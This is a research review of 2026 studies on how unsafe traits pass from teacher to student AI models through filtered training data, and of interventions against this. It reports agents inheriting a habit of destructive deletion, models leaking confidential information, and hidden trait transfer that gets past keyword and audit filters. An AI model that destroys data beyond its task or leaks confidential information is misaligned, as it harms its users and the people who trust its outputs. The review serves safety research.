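Agents are trained on trajectories, which are records of steps planned or taken. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher on 150 tasks that called for deleting something, until it habitually deleted things. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks such as listing files. The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word for deletion or named a destructive tool, and trained a student on the rest.

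The student received 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a milder action. In one test it only wrote a plan. In another it carried out actions and saw their results, so it could investigate before deciding. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. Another learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions in place of deletion.

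| Model | Destructive action first, plan only | Destructive action first, with execution | Run ended with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Random-task control | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Same-format control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the plan-only test, even the random-task control became much more destructive. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the teachers' terse style, which taught students to commit to an action immediately. When agents could look around before acting, both controls chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the untrained model. The deleting teacher's student still did so 20 percentage points more often than the same-format control, which is better evidence of a transferred trait.

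The researchers then asked a language model to audit the data for any hint of destruction. It removed one of the 1,200 trajectories from the three training runs, and the average rate of destructive choices in the plan-only test rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. The separate runs show how little the rise means:

| Run | Plans kept out of 400 | Student after keyword filter | Student after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
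| 1 | 64 | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| 2 | 245 | 8.8% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 127 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Average | | 35.5% | 41.8% |

The audit changed only the second run's data, so that run accounts for the whole rise. If deleting one plan and retraining can change a student's result by 19 points, three runs are too few to measure a filter's benefit precisely. They do show that the trait can remain after both filters.

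Dang and colleagues couldn't find what carried the trait. The remaining plans used milder actions than those of the same-format control, so a student that copied the visible actions should have become more cautious. They suggest that the filter might pass on information. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the teacher's habit influenced which tasks stayed in the data. Someone checking the remaining plans one by one would not see this pattern. This selection effect can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trait also transferred in larger models whose filters kept most of the data.

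The student's habit also had limits. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students rarely destroyed anything.

In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 trajectories in which an agent took harmful steps, such as stopping another program to free up resources. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the trajectories. The main test measured how often the trained model leaked confidential information in an unrelated scenario.

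| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| With harmful steps | 24.9% |
| Same trajectories with the harmful steps removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. Each model had 1,000 test runs, enough to detect a reduction of nine points, though one of about four could have gone unnoticed. Nine points is the gap between the filtered data and Gemini's harmless data. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent is spread throughout the trajectory and calls this a form of phantom transfer. The teacher and student models came from different families, so the effect can't depend on shared starting weights.

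However, the harmful and harmless sets came from different instructions, so they may differ in more than intent. Dixit used only one prompt for the leaking scenario, and the rates might not hold for other wordings. The trained models also showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

### Interventions that worked better

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits in a model's training data and tried to stop it from learning them. They made 5% of the prompts in both the SFT and preference data teach a trait such as cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence or a habit of bringing up goblins. They tested four interventions:

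- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the trait. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which the researchers remove afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations toward the trait during training, so that its weights have less need to produce it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward.
- Token filtering leaves out of training the individual tokens that a classifier associates with the trait.

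Reward shaping replaces the reward r with

r′ = r − λs

where s is the response's trait score and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the preference data imply a reward of 3 for a cheerful answer and 2 for an equally useful plain one, and the trait scores are 1 and 0. With λ = 1, both answers get a reward of 2, so training no longer favours the cheerful one.

The interventions substantially reduced the planted traits, though how much depended on the trait and the method. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits, which aren't tied to particular words. It worked much better on formatting habits such as bold text and emojis, for which token filtering and reward shaping gave the strongest and most consistent results.

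In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee report that removing examples from Olmo's SFT data had little effect on most of the broad behaviours they targeted, including bold formatting. This is compatible with Bhalla and colleagues' result, because they aimed to undo the extra formatting that preference optimization adds after SFT, while Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits from SFT itself. Olmo may already have learned those habits from similar text before SFT.

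Planted traits are also easier to remove than inherited ones. Bhalla and colleagues knew which examples they had altered, and deleting them would have left an ordinary training run, whereas nobody has a list of the examples behind Gemini's date confusion.

All four interventions require someone to name the trait first. To help identify traits, Bhalla and colleagues developed a method that compares the features of preferred and rejected responses before training. Its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how strongly different groups of features changed during training. In Olmo's preference data, the method found examples that favoured complying with unsafe requests, and a model trained on the data became less safe. Curators would find it harder to hide their influence from an auditor who can run this comparison.

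Training on preference pairs can also remove a trait that training on filtered examples doesn't. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) developed the test of negative emotion that Google DeepMind adapted, and found that Gemma 3 27B often responded to repeated rejection with despair. They collected calm responses by reassuring the model in the prompt, kept only those with almost no frustration, and removed the reassurance from the prompts. SFT on 650 of these responses did not reduce the distress. DPO on 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same question, cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to other subjects.

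The Bradley-Terry model may explain this, because it compares the two responses in each pair. Gemma wrote both, so many of its other habits would appear in both and cancel out, leaving calmness as the main difference. SFT on the calm responses also teaches everything else they share with Gemma's usual writing. Soligo and colleagues did not test this explanation. The trained model still had trouble recovering once a response had become very distressed. When they made it continue such responses, 38% of the continuations were highly frustrated.

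Filtering works better for knowledge and skills than for traits. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing selected tokens from training data suppressed an unwanted capability, and that this suppression was ten times more resistant to attempts to retrain the capability than suppression by a leading method for making a finished model forget. Filtering likely works less well for traits because a model can pick up a teacher's manner from responses on almost any subject, whereas it can't easily reconstruct a technical fact it has never read.

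### Who wrote the data and what they contain

In several of these studies, an auditor would have learned more from knowing the source of the data than from checking each example. Dixit's two harmless datasets covered the same tasks, but the student trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs leaked more often than the student trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the lists of numbers passed the same filter whether or not the teacher had the trait.

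Even after filtering, a teacher can influence a student only through the data. That influence may lie in the teacher's wording, its choice of steps, or which examples survive the filter. Faint traces in phantom-transfer data show that careful readers can sometimes find it. Filters fail when they check only for the trait itself and miss these other signs.

The model that wrote most of the data does not determine every trait. After the Google DeepMind team replaced the date responses, Gemini 3.1 Pro had still written about 93% of the data, but the student no longer showed the date confusion. When the team deleted those prompts instead, the student behaved like the model that had written the remaining responses. For this trait at least, the student followed examples that covered the situation when there were any, and followed the teacher's other responses only when there were none.

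Rewriting responses with another teacher is therefore a stronger remedy than deleting them, but the student may also pick up the new teacher's traits. Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks, because inspecting the data is not enough. To test the teacher, an auditor has to know which model wrote the data, and it may be impossible to tell from the dataset alone.
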